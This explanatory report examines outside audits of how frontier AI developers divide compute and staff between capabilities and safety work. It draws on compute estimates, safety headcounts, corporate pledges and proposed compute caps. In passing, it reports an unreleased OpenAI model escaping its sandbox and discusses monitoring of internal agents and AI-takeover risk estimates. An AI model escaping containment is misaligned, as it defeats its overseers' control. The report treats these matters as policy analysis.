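# Third-party audits of how frontier AI developers allocate compute and safety staff

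## What would an outside audit of a developer's resources examine?

In an outside audit of a frontier AI developer's resources, independent auditors would examine how the company divides its computing power and staff between making AI models more capable and making them safer. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Their executives decide this split in private and can change it without telling anyone outside the company. An auditor would read internal records, talk to staff, compare the findings with what the company has claimed or promised, and report to the board, a regulator or the public.

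How developers divide their compute and talent is now a policy question as well as a management one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes to define the "pacing" of AI development by this division. If companies automate their own AI research past a set risk threshold, policy would give them a reason to move compute and talent from the risky activities to serving customers and building applications, or to research that makes further automation safer. Whoever ran such a scheme would first need to know where the compute and talent were.

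### Compute and its competing uses

Compute means the processing power of AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers run by the tens of thousands in data centres. The simplest unit for counting it is the GPU-hour, which is one chip in use for one hour. Chips of different generations do different amounts of work in an hour, so a count across a mixed fleet needs a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. A job that occupies 10,000 GPUs for thirty days takes 7.2 million GPU-hours that no other team in the company can use.

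The largest single computing jobs are training runs. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from a very large body of data. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward signal for success. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to decide which ideas to use in the next big run, and they use existing models to generate training data. All of this is capabilities research, which is work that makes models more capable. Running a finished model is called inference. Developers run external inference for customers and internal inference for their own purposes, such as coding agents that write the company's software.

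Safety research, meaning work to reduce the risks of models without much changing their capabilities, also consists largely of training and running models, so it needs the same chips. Everyday precautions take compute too. OpenAI puts the compute overhead of the monitoring it introduced in August 2026 at about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that overhead is spread evenly across jobs, one that used to take 100 GPU-hours now takes about 120.

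A developer cannot add chips overnight, so in any given month, more chips for one use, such as serving customers, means fewer for another, such as research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that "we're in a world that's compute scarce". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which he said that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research.

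Companies disclose little about how they divide compute among teams, but Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, describes the procedure at OpenAI. His sources were about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Teams received a compute budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and between reviews researchers could request "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects. According to the sources, OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests. The sources spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, so this is one side's account, and it describes the company as it was more than two years ago.

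Staff are the second resource that safety and capabilities work both draw on. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment (the effort to make a model behave as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It was then moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. People are less interchangeable than GPUs, because an engineer who has spent years on pretraining may need time to become useful on alignment.

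An audit has to examine compute and staff together, because a headcount alone can make a safety team look functional when it lacks the compute for some of its work. OpenAI's Superalignment team still had about 25 people when the company disbanded it in May 2024, but a source told Kahn that a lack of compute had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Why the division cannot be read from outside

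For *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Mint columnist asked the large developers how many people they employed on safety, but they declined to say. A business intelligence firm then estimated the number for her from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low but again declined to give their own figures. Anthropic added that it embeds safety across its key teams, which may well be true and would make a count by job title nearly useless.

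Statements about compute are no easier to use. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) that long-term, foundational research accounts for "the majority of our compute and investment". He was answering people who thought that ChatGPT had crowded out such research. Outsiders cannot check this claim. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show how much goes to safety, since foundational research can be almost entirely work on capabilities.

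Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details of their compute use confidential. A competitor who knew how many chips a developer had committed to one training run could estimate the size of the next model and roughly when it would arrive. Rivals and investors could also infer a good deal about the company's costs from the ratio of customer inference to research. But developers withhold far more than trade secrets. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes public disclosure about automated AI research, a related subject, as minimal, with much of the best information held inside the companies.

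The figures also go out of date quickly. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "We've shifted a lot of compute". One of the pauses lasted two weeks. Because the allocation can change from one week to the next, an audit needs to average it over a stated period. A measurement taken at a single point may fall in an unusual fortnight.

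The main difficulty is that no common accounting standard exists, so two honest people can calculate different shares from the same records. The clearest example is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One of the sources in Kahn said that nobody ever defined how to calculate it. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 GPUs by then. If the pledge meant 20% in every year, the team was due 20,000 GPUs, or 80,000 GPU-years in all. If it meant 5% a year, the team was due 5,000 GPUs, or 20,000 GPU-years. The source said it could also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. An auditor who found the team using 1,500 GPUs after twelve months would have had to report a serious breach on the first reading and full compliance on the last.

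Monitoring raises the same problem. If it adds 20 GPU-hours to every 100, a developer that counts those hours as "safety" can report that a sixth of its compute goes to safety without running any new safety experiments. Whether that description is fair depends on how safety compute is defined, and someone has to write that definition beforehand.

Compute is one of the easier things about AI to measure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its allocation to training or inference among the properties that outsiders can verify today or in the near future, and includes human-led audits among the methods. This seems right for the split between training and inference, but it does not directly extend to the split between safety and capabilities work, because each involves both training and inference, and a chip does the same arithmetic for either.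 One proposed solution is a verified compute allocation disclosure, a regular company report on compute use that an outside auditor checks.

### What makes an inspection an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of a frontier AI audit. Its contributors come from universities, think tanks and organisations that test AI models. It defines an audit as independent outsiders using deep and secure access to non-public information to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and the paper gives a figure for training compute as an example. The paper also grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels.

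A model evaluation is narrower. The evaluator gives an AI system tasks and records what it does, perhaps to learn whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. The score would be the same whether the developer's safety team had ten GPUs or ten thousand. Brundage and colleagues, who use "evaluation" for measuring organisations as well as models, argue that judging a whole company by one component tested in isolation leads to what they call an abstraction error.

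An audit of safety practices checks whether a developer follows its own safety policy, protects its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model operates) and tests its systems before using them. A company could pass on every point and still put almost nothing into research on the risks of its next generation of models. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do, to review internal data and interview staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. So outsiders can examine a company's internal data, at least when it invites them. The reported finding was about the speed of development, though, and an audit of resources would have to use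 the same kind of records to find out how the company divides its compute and staff.

A company's own staff conduct its internal reviews. They know the projects and code names, and they don't need permission to find out what a cluster is doing. But Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on these reviews. Close-knit groups tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Reviewers also work for a business that wants to release products, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or approve a system early. In *The Launch of AVERI*, which announces a non-profit to promote outside audits, Brundage writes that companies should not "check their own homework". The objection is stronger for reviews of resources, because the executives who would receive an unwelcome internal review also set the budget under review.

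Only half of the paper's definition, however, transfers easily to an audit of resources. The paper lists compute allocation among the things an auditor should have access to, along with model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, and treats it as evidence about safety and security. In an audit of resources, the auditor examines the allocation itself. An auditor with the right records could verify a claim such as Chen's, but could evaluate the allocation against a standard only if someone had already said how much safety research is enough.

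### Advisory and managerial authority

Suppose a safety team can use 2,000 GPUs in January but only 1,000 in June. An auditor finds the drop in the scheduling records, notes that the company had promised to keep the team at 2,000, and recommends that it restore the other 1,000. Only an executive can do that, and he would have to take the GPUs from another team that is using them.

The auditor in this example has advisory authority, which is the power to inspect, report and recommend. The executive has managerial authority, which is the power to set budgets, assign staff and compute, or stop a project. The audits that Brundage and colleagues describe are advisory. Their reports set out scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board and executives receive the full text, as do regulators in some cases, and the public may see a summary. An auditor who set this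 year's compute budget would be examining her own decision next year, which is a practical reason to keep auditors out of management.

An auditor can be backed by public authority without becoming a manager. Mathur reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models, and that regulators have the power to block releases, training or internal deployment where they judge the risk unacceptable. A regulator with that power could free chips by stopping a training run, but that would not send any of them to the safety team.

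### Detecting a division and changing it

Whether an auditor can find out how a company really divides its compute and staff is a separate question from whether the audit leads the company to divide them differently.

An audit can detect a shortfall without changing anything. In the example above, the auditor's figure of 1,000 GPUs may be exact and undisputed, and the executive may still leave the budget alone. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. According to the account in Kahn, the Superalignment team knew it had far less than 20%, and the executives who turned down its requests were in a position to know it too, but the shortage persisted. The sources also said that when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had led the team, stopped taking part, the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its chips. The case suggests that information alone may not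 move resources. It is weaker evidence about audits, because no independent person was there to tell the board or the public about the shortfall while the team still existed.

An audit can also change how a developer allocates its resources even if it fails to measure the allocation. A chief executive who knows that auditors will arrive in October may give the safety team another 1,000 GPUs in August to avoid embarrassment. The auditors may then be unable to sort the project names in the company's logs into safety and capabilities, and report that they could not determine safety's share of compute. A less welcome response is for the company to relabel existing work as "safety" without changing it. The reported share would rise, and an auditor with weak methods would record a success.

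Measuring a real change accurately does not show what caused it. OpenAI moved compute in August 2026 after a model had escaped its sandbox. Anthropic's reassignment of more than 100 people became public within weeks of METR's findings, but Amodei presented the company's new measures as a proactive step towards a higher standard of safety, and neither Mathur nor WPXI attributes them to the review. Crediting an audit with such a shift would require some idea of what the company would have done without the audit.

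## What is publicly known about how developers divide compute and staff?

Public evidence is much better on how many chips a developer uses than on what it uses them for. Analysts have estimated the total compute of five large developers, and for some companies they can split spending between research and serving customers, but their estimates include no figure for safety. Most figures for safety staff are outsiders' counts, and three of the developers have disputed the best-known count.

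### Total compute, developer by developer

Most of the compute figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for December 2025 in H100-equivalents. The estimates include rented chips but, for Google and Meta, exclude chips that the parent company uses for other business.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
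|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity published by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip holdings and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip holdings and a guess at the lab's share |
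| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known data centres, mainly in Memphis |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity over time: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from power capacity. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. If OpenAI had only H100s, 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so the same power would supply the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI uses a mix of chips, and Epoch's median estimate falls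 between these two figures.

Epoch also checks its power-based estimates against OpenAI's spending. Press reports put OpenAI's cloud bill at $16.3 billion for 2025. Dividing that by the likely price of a GPU-hour gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, close to the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 from the power method, even though OpenAI has disclosed more than any other developer.

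Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's capacity starts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put the figure at 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor, OpenAI has reasons to skew the number, so Epoch gives it a wide margin of error. Leased sites offer some support for the figure. Epoch estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while by the memo's figure it had nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but Epoch does not determine which.

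AI compute at Google and Meta is even harder to estimate, because outsiders have to guess how the parent company divides its chips. Epoch estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which is about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. It says that the two DeepMind shares need "significant guesswork". It puts the AI lab's share of Meta's chips at 33% to 80% and calls this estimate "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". An auditor with either company's allocation records could measure that company's split directly.

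### Research, final training runs and inference

The most detailed public breakdown of a developer's compute spending is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch based it on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September and that journalists had seen, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which puts actual spending at $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion for all research and development (R&D) compute. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the R&D total would be $6 billion.

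Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. An auditor who looked only at the final training runs of released models would therefore see about a tenth of the R&D compute.

The final-run figure is itself a wide estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low ends of these ranges give 86 million GPU-hours and a cost of $130 million, while the high ends give 396 million GPU-hours and $1.2 billion. Neither extreme is likely, since all three inputs would have to fall at the same end of their ranges.

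Epoch AI has comparable splits for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. It calls the Anthropic split "somewhat speculative". The R&D figure comes from press reports of company projections made in December 2025. The inference figure comes from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost the other 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed on the stock market in January 2026, come from their listing documents and are the most reliable of the group.

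| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

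OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025, but R&D's share of the company's total compute spending fell by about a third. Whether OpenAI appears to be slowing its research therefore depends on which figure one uses. There is no similar accounting breakdown for DeepMind, but Epoch cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, that DeepMind's training uses roughly 40% of Google's total compute capacity.

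### Why these methods cannot isolate safety research

Power data, leases and financial reports can indicate how much compute a company buys, but not how much of it goes to safety research. A cloud provider charges the same for an hour of GPU time whether the customer is testing a model for deception or training it to write better code. Both jobs run in the same data centre and presumably appear on the same R&D line of the accounts. The figures set only an uninformative upper limit, since OpenAI's safety research in 2024 can't have used more than the company's total R&D compute of about $5 billion.

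An outsider also cannot work out safety compute by subtracting other uses from the total. Suppose safety research took 5% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, or about 87,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's median estimate of the total. The 90% interval for that total spans more than 900,000 H100-equivalents, so safety compute could double or fall to zero without a noticeable change in the estimate. Better satellite images or more accurate electricity figures would narrow the interval but would not show what the chips were used for.

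Access to records would not remove all of the uncertainty, because some of it is about what to count as a developer's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that OpenAI may not be able to reassign to research. According to Epoch's documentation, including or excluding such arrangements changes a developer's total by 10 to 25%. Counting them makes the share for every kind of research, including safety research, look smaller.

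### Counts of safety staff

The best-known count of safety staff is in Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), a Bloomberg column of 18 March that calls the count "a rough estimate". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short web summary, reports second-hand that roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, worked full-time on safety. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Anthropic and DeepMind together.

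This is very likely the estimate in the Mint column that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called too low. It is also out of date, because Anthropic transferred more than 100 people in the autumn of 2026, equal to more than a quarter of the four-company total. Some of those people went to security and monitoring, however, which Olson's count may not have included.

Safety staff also become a smaller share of a company when the rest of it grows faster. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post and not a strong source, says that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. If it had 200 safety staff in March and that number stayed the same, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%.

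Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks). He described people "individually giving up". Jan Leike, one of the heads of the Superalignment team, had resigned earlier that year, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo knew the people involved, but he had been gone for four months when Fortune published the interview. His figure also counts only those who stayed from the original group, so it leaves out any replacements OpenAI hired.

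Team dissolutions are easier to confirm than headcounts but harder to interpret. After disbanding its Superalignment team, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, in February 2026 according to Intelligibberish. The Mission Alignment team's job was to make sure that the company's work benefited humanity, but it is unclear whether this involved technical research. Neither closure shows how many team members continued similar work elsewhere in the company. Later in 2026, OpenAI still listed eight safety subteams and projects.

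### The claim of 200 in 20,000

A claim circulating in 2026 is that more than 20,000 people are working on AGI and fewer than 200 of them focus on safety. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, an article in Tom's Guide, attributes the figures to the film *The AI Doc* but doesn't name a speaker or explain who did the counting. In an older essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, similarly compared about 100,000 researchers working on machine-learning capabilities with 300 working on alignment. There is no evidence that the film took its numbers from him.

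The film's ratio does not match Olson's count. Her figures show about 200 safety staff at OpenAI alone, and her total for the four companies is nearly twice the film's figure for the whole field. The film must either define "safety" more narrowly, perhaps as research on losing control of very advanced systems, or use an old number. Its figure of 20,000 is almost double the total staff of the four companies in Olson's count, including lawyers and salespeople, so it must also cover people at other companies or in universities.

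The share of people who work on safety is under 1% in the film, 3.4% in Olson's count and 0.3% in Aschenbrenner's essay. All three figures suggest that safety specialists are a small minority. The highest is about eleven times the lowest, and the difference seems to come mostly from counting different people. An auditor could not use any of these figures as a baseline for a particular company.

### What developers say when asked

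The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has tried asking developers directly. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, grades nine developers on 37 indicators of safety practice, but none measures the share of compute or staff that goes to safety. The closest indicator tracks whether companies publish technical safety research, which is an output rather than a resource.

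The index also includes a survey, which FLI sent to the companies in April 2026. One question asks each developer to list its technical safety teams, describe what they do and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once under his or her primary team. It asks companies to distinguish immediate product safety, such as blocking harmful requests, from longer-term research. An auditor could hardly ask for less, and the answers still contain only one number:

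- OpenAI named the leaders of two groups, Safety Systems and Alignment, and listed eight subteams and projects. It gave no headcount.
- Anthropic named its alignment science, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards teams "and more", also without a headcount.
- Meta named a preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team and an AI security team, and gave no numbers.
- Google DeepMind returned the survey but appears to have left this question blank.
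- Z.ai reported "10+" technical staff in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety.

xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey. In xAI's case FLI found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", which agrees with Olson's two or three people. The survey's questions on safety practices and teams do not ask about compute at all.

FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. This matters little for a team list, because a false entry would be easy to expose, but companies could much more easily inflate a headcount or a compute share.

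Developers have published some figures in 2026 that bear on safety resources, but none shows what share of compute or staff goes to safety research. OpenAI's estimate of 20% overhead for monitoring comes closest to a compute figure, but it covers precautions, not research. FLI records that OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute set up for outside researchers. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic has chosen as an embedded evaluator, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

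Anthropic's part would be $200 million a year if spread evenly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that the company's compute bill would reach about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitment would be less than 1% of annual compute spending. Anthropic's total safety spending could be a larger share, because the commitment is a minimum and may not include the salaries and chips of its existing safety teams.

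None of these figures for safety, whether of staff, compute or money, has been independently verified against a developer's internal records.

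## Against what standard could a division of resources be judged?

An auditor who finds that a developer used 6% of its compute for safety research last quarter still has to decide whether 6% is acceptable. That share would meet a company promise of 5% but violate a law requiring 25%. If the company's own safety plan called for experiments that would have taken 10%, then 6% was too little to carry out the plan, whatever the company had promised. If a regulator limits the total risk a developer may create, the 6% is only one piece of evidence about that risk.

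### The company's own promises

A developer's own commitments are the least intrusive standard, because nobody else has to decide how much safety research is enough. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses how an independent party could assess whether a developer is following its safety framework, the document in which the company says how it will manage severe risks from its models. The paper lists better compliance and reassurance for people inside and outside the company as expected benefits, and security risks, extra cost and damage to the company's reputation as possible drawbacks. But a compliance review covers resources only if the framework contains a commitment about them, so a developer whose framework never mentions compute can pass even if its safety team gets very little.

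OpenAI's July 2023 pledge is a good test of what an auditor needs from a promise because it mentioned compute. It promised the Superalignment team, over four years, 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", but Kahn's sources said the team received far less. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

In August 2024, after a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said in July 2023, but the two versions differ in ways that would matter a great deal to an auditor.

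Altman's version is looser about what counts. The original pledge was for one research problem, while "safety efforts" could include filters and tests for products already on sale. His version would also require much more compute, because it drops the words "to date". OpenAI's published power capacity was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If 0.2 gigawatts approximates what the company had secured by July 2023, the original pledge came to 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of capacity at the end of 2025. Altman's wording would have required 0.38 gigawatts, more than nine times as much.

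To audit the pledge, someone would have had to settle at least three things in advance:

- **The denominator.** "Secured" could mean the chips running in July 2023, or it could include chips on order. It is also unclear whether the chips on which Microsoft served OpenAI's models to its own customers belonged in the total.
- **The period.** The pledge had no yearly or quarterly schedule.
- **What counts.** The pledge left open whether safety experiments by other teams counted, and whether the company had to let the team use the compute or only to offer it.

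An auditable version of the pledge might have read: "In every quarter until June 2027, the Superalignment team's jobs will use at least 20% of the GPU-hours that the chips running at OpenAI on 5 July 2023 could supply." The 100,000 GPUs assumed earlier could supply about 219 million GPU-hours a quarter, so the team would be due about 44 million. A team that kept 1,500 GPUs busy all quarter would have used 3.3 million, a clear breach. However, even this version doesn't specify who should get the compute if the team is disbanded, and OpenAI disbanded it with three years of the pledge left.

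### A company can rewrite its promises

An auditor can use a precise promise as a standard only while it stays in force. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

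Suppose Anthropic had continued training in both January and March of that year, with safeguards that fell short and a rival close behind. An auditor would have had to report a breach in January and compliance in March for the same conduct. The rewritten policy gives outsiders more to read, since it relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps, but it requires less of the company when the risk is high and the race is close.

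A commitment can also allow exceptions. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes a 2025 change to OpenAI's safety framework that allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To check whether OpenAI had used this clause properly, an auditor would also need to know about the competitor's safeguards.

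An auditor would also have to choose which document to use. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept the RSP alongside it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, treats this as evidence that a company will write one submission for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

Outsiders can apply a company's own criterion once they have inside evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared METR's findings about Anthropic with the company's RSP. She concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. An auditor of resources could do the same with a promise about compute. The auditor could also judge each quarter against the version of the promise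 in force when the quarter began and list every later change in the report, which would at least make it embarrassing for the company to rewrite the promise.

### Floors and caps set from outside

One possible standard is a share set by the government, which the company cannot change. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, proposes two minimums for American frontier developers. They would have to use at least 70% of their compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research whose results and code they publish. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research.

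Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and about the same on inference. Under the proposal, $11.2 billion of that $16 billion would have gone to serving customers, $4 billion to published safety research and $0.8 billion to capabilities. If nearly all of OpenAI's R&D compute went to capabilities, its spending on capabilities compute would have fallen by about nine-tenths.

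The AI Futures Project would start the safety floor at about 5% rather than 25%. It considers 5% low enough to be harmless even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the floor once the published work showed progress on safety without too much on capabilities. Publication is meant to spare auditors from having to separate the two kinds of research, since a company that used this compute for capabilities work would also advance its rivals' work. The group still expects the safety compute to produce some capabilities progress. In its forecasts, it assumes that the 25% produces as much as another 5% of compute spent on capabilities would, which doubles the effective capabilities allowance.

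The inference minimum has a loophole too. A developer could sell inference to an outside firm, have the firm generate training data with it, and buy the data back. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

Three months later, the same group published a simpler rule. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a capabilities cap that would limit capabilities research to 15% of a developer's compute from January 2027. The cap would cover any compute that has a positive effect on capabilities, including a safety experiment that also improves the model. Auditors would check compliance through the company's verified compute allocation disclosures.

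A cap on capabilities research does not guarantee any compute for safety research. Larsen and Dean illustrate their idea with a hypothetical company that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to about 20%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research that does not advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. The company could equally have given all the freed compute to customers and left that research at 4%. An auditor who confirmed that a company had respected its cap would therefore learn little about whether its safety research had enough compute.

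The two authors roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use the time to set up a more durable policy. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. The August proposal is also tentative. Its authors spent most of a week on it and disagreed about whether aggressive limits would already be a good idea, although all of them wanted to try moderate ones immediately.

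Cutting research compute by three-quarters would buy only a year, partly because total compute keeps growing. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. If a developer's compute kept tripling every year, a cut from 64% to 15% would set its capabilities research back by about 16 months, after which it would have as many chips for that research as before the cut. This estimate leaves out the help that AI systems give to AI research, which a proper forecast has to include. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that each step up in capability needs multiplicatively more compute, so a company that gives up a large share loses less ground than one might expect. A cap written as a percentage therefore weakens over time unless the regulator keeps lowering it.

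### Enough for a stated safety plan

An auditor could also start from the work that needs doing. The developer would state what safety research and monitoring it intends to complete before its next model, and the auditor would estimate the compute and staff this requires and compare the estimate with the budget.

Suppose a developer's safety plan lists four experiments of 3 million GPU-hours each, plus monitoring for internal agents that use 40 million GPU-hours. If monitoring adds 20% to the agents' compute, as OpenAI's does, it needs 8 million GPU-hours, and the whole plan needs 20 million. A company that has budgeted 14 million will have to drop something. An auditor can report that shortfall without deciding what percentage of compute should go to safety. She could have reached a similar finding about OpenAI's Superalignment team without settling what the company's pledge of 20% of its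 compute meant. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses this kind of test when it asks developers for "appropriate" resources.

If the standard is whether the budget covers the developer's plan, a developer can fully meet it with an unambitious plan, such as running one small experiment. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the plan is good enough, which is much harder than checking whether the budget covers it.

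IFP would tie the amount to the danger by requiring companies to move compute and talent only after they cross a risk threshold. A developer whose work turns out to be harmless would not have to move any. But IFP has not yet said where the thresholds should be, and it lists the best use of the freed resources as an open question. An auditor could not apply the scheme without answers to both.

### A limit on total risk

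The AI Futures Project considers compute shares an imperfect proxy for its goal of making frontier AI less dangerous. Its ideal rule would limit risk directly, for example by barring any company from creating more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Several outside assessors with employee-level access to each company would estimate its risk for a coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates.

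The 1% monthly limit comes from an example with admittedly uncertain numbers. The assessors in the example believe that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They think the rule could reduce this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 1% risk in each gives a total risk of 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. The total stays near 40% only if the period remains about 18 months. If the rule stretched it to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%.

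The paper calls the threshold "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Some politicians would not accept any such threshold. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted by Common Dreams in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

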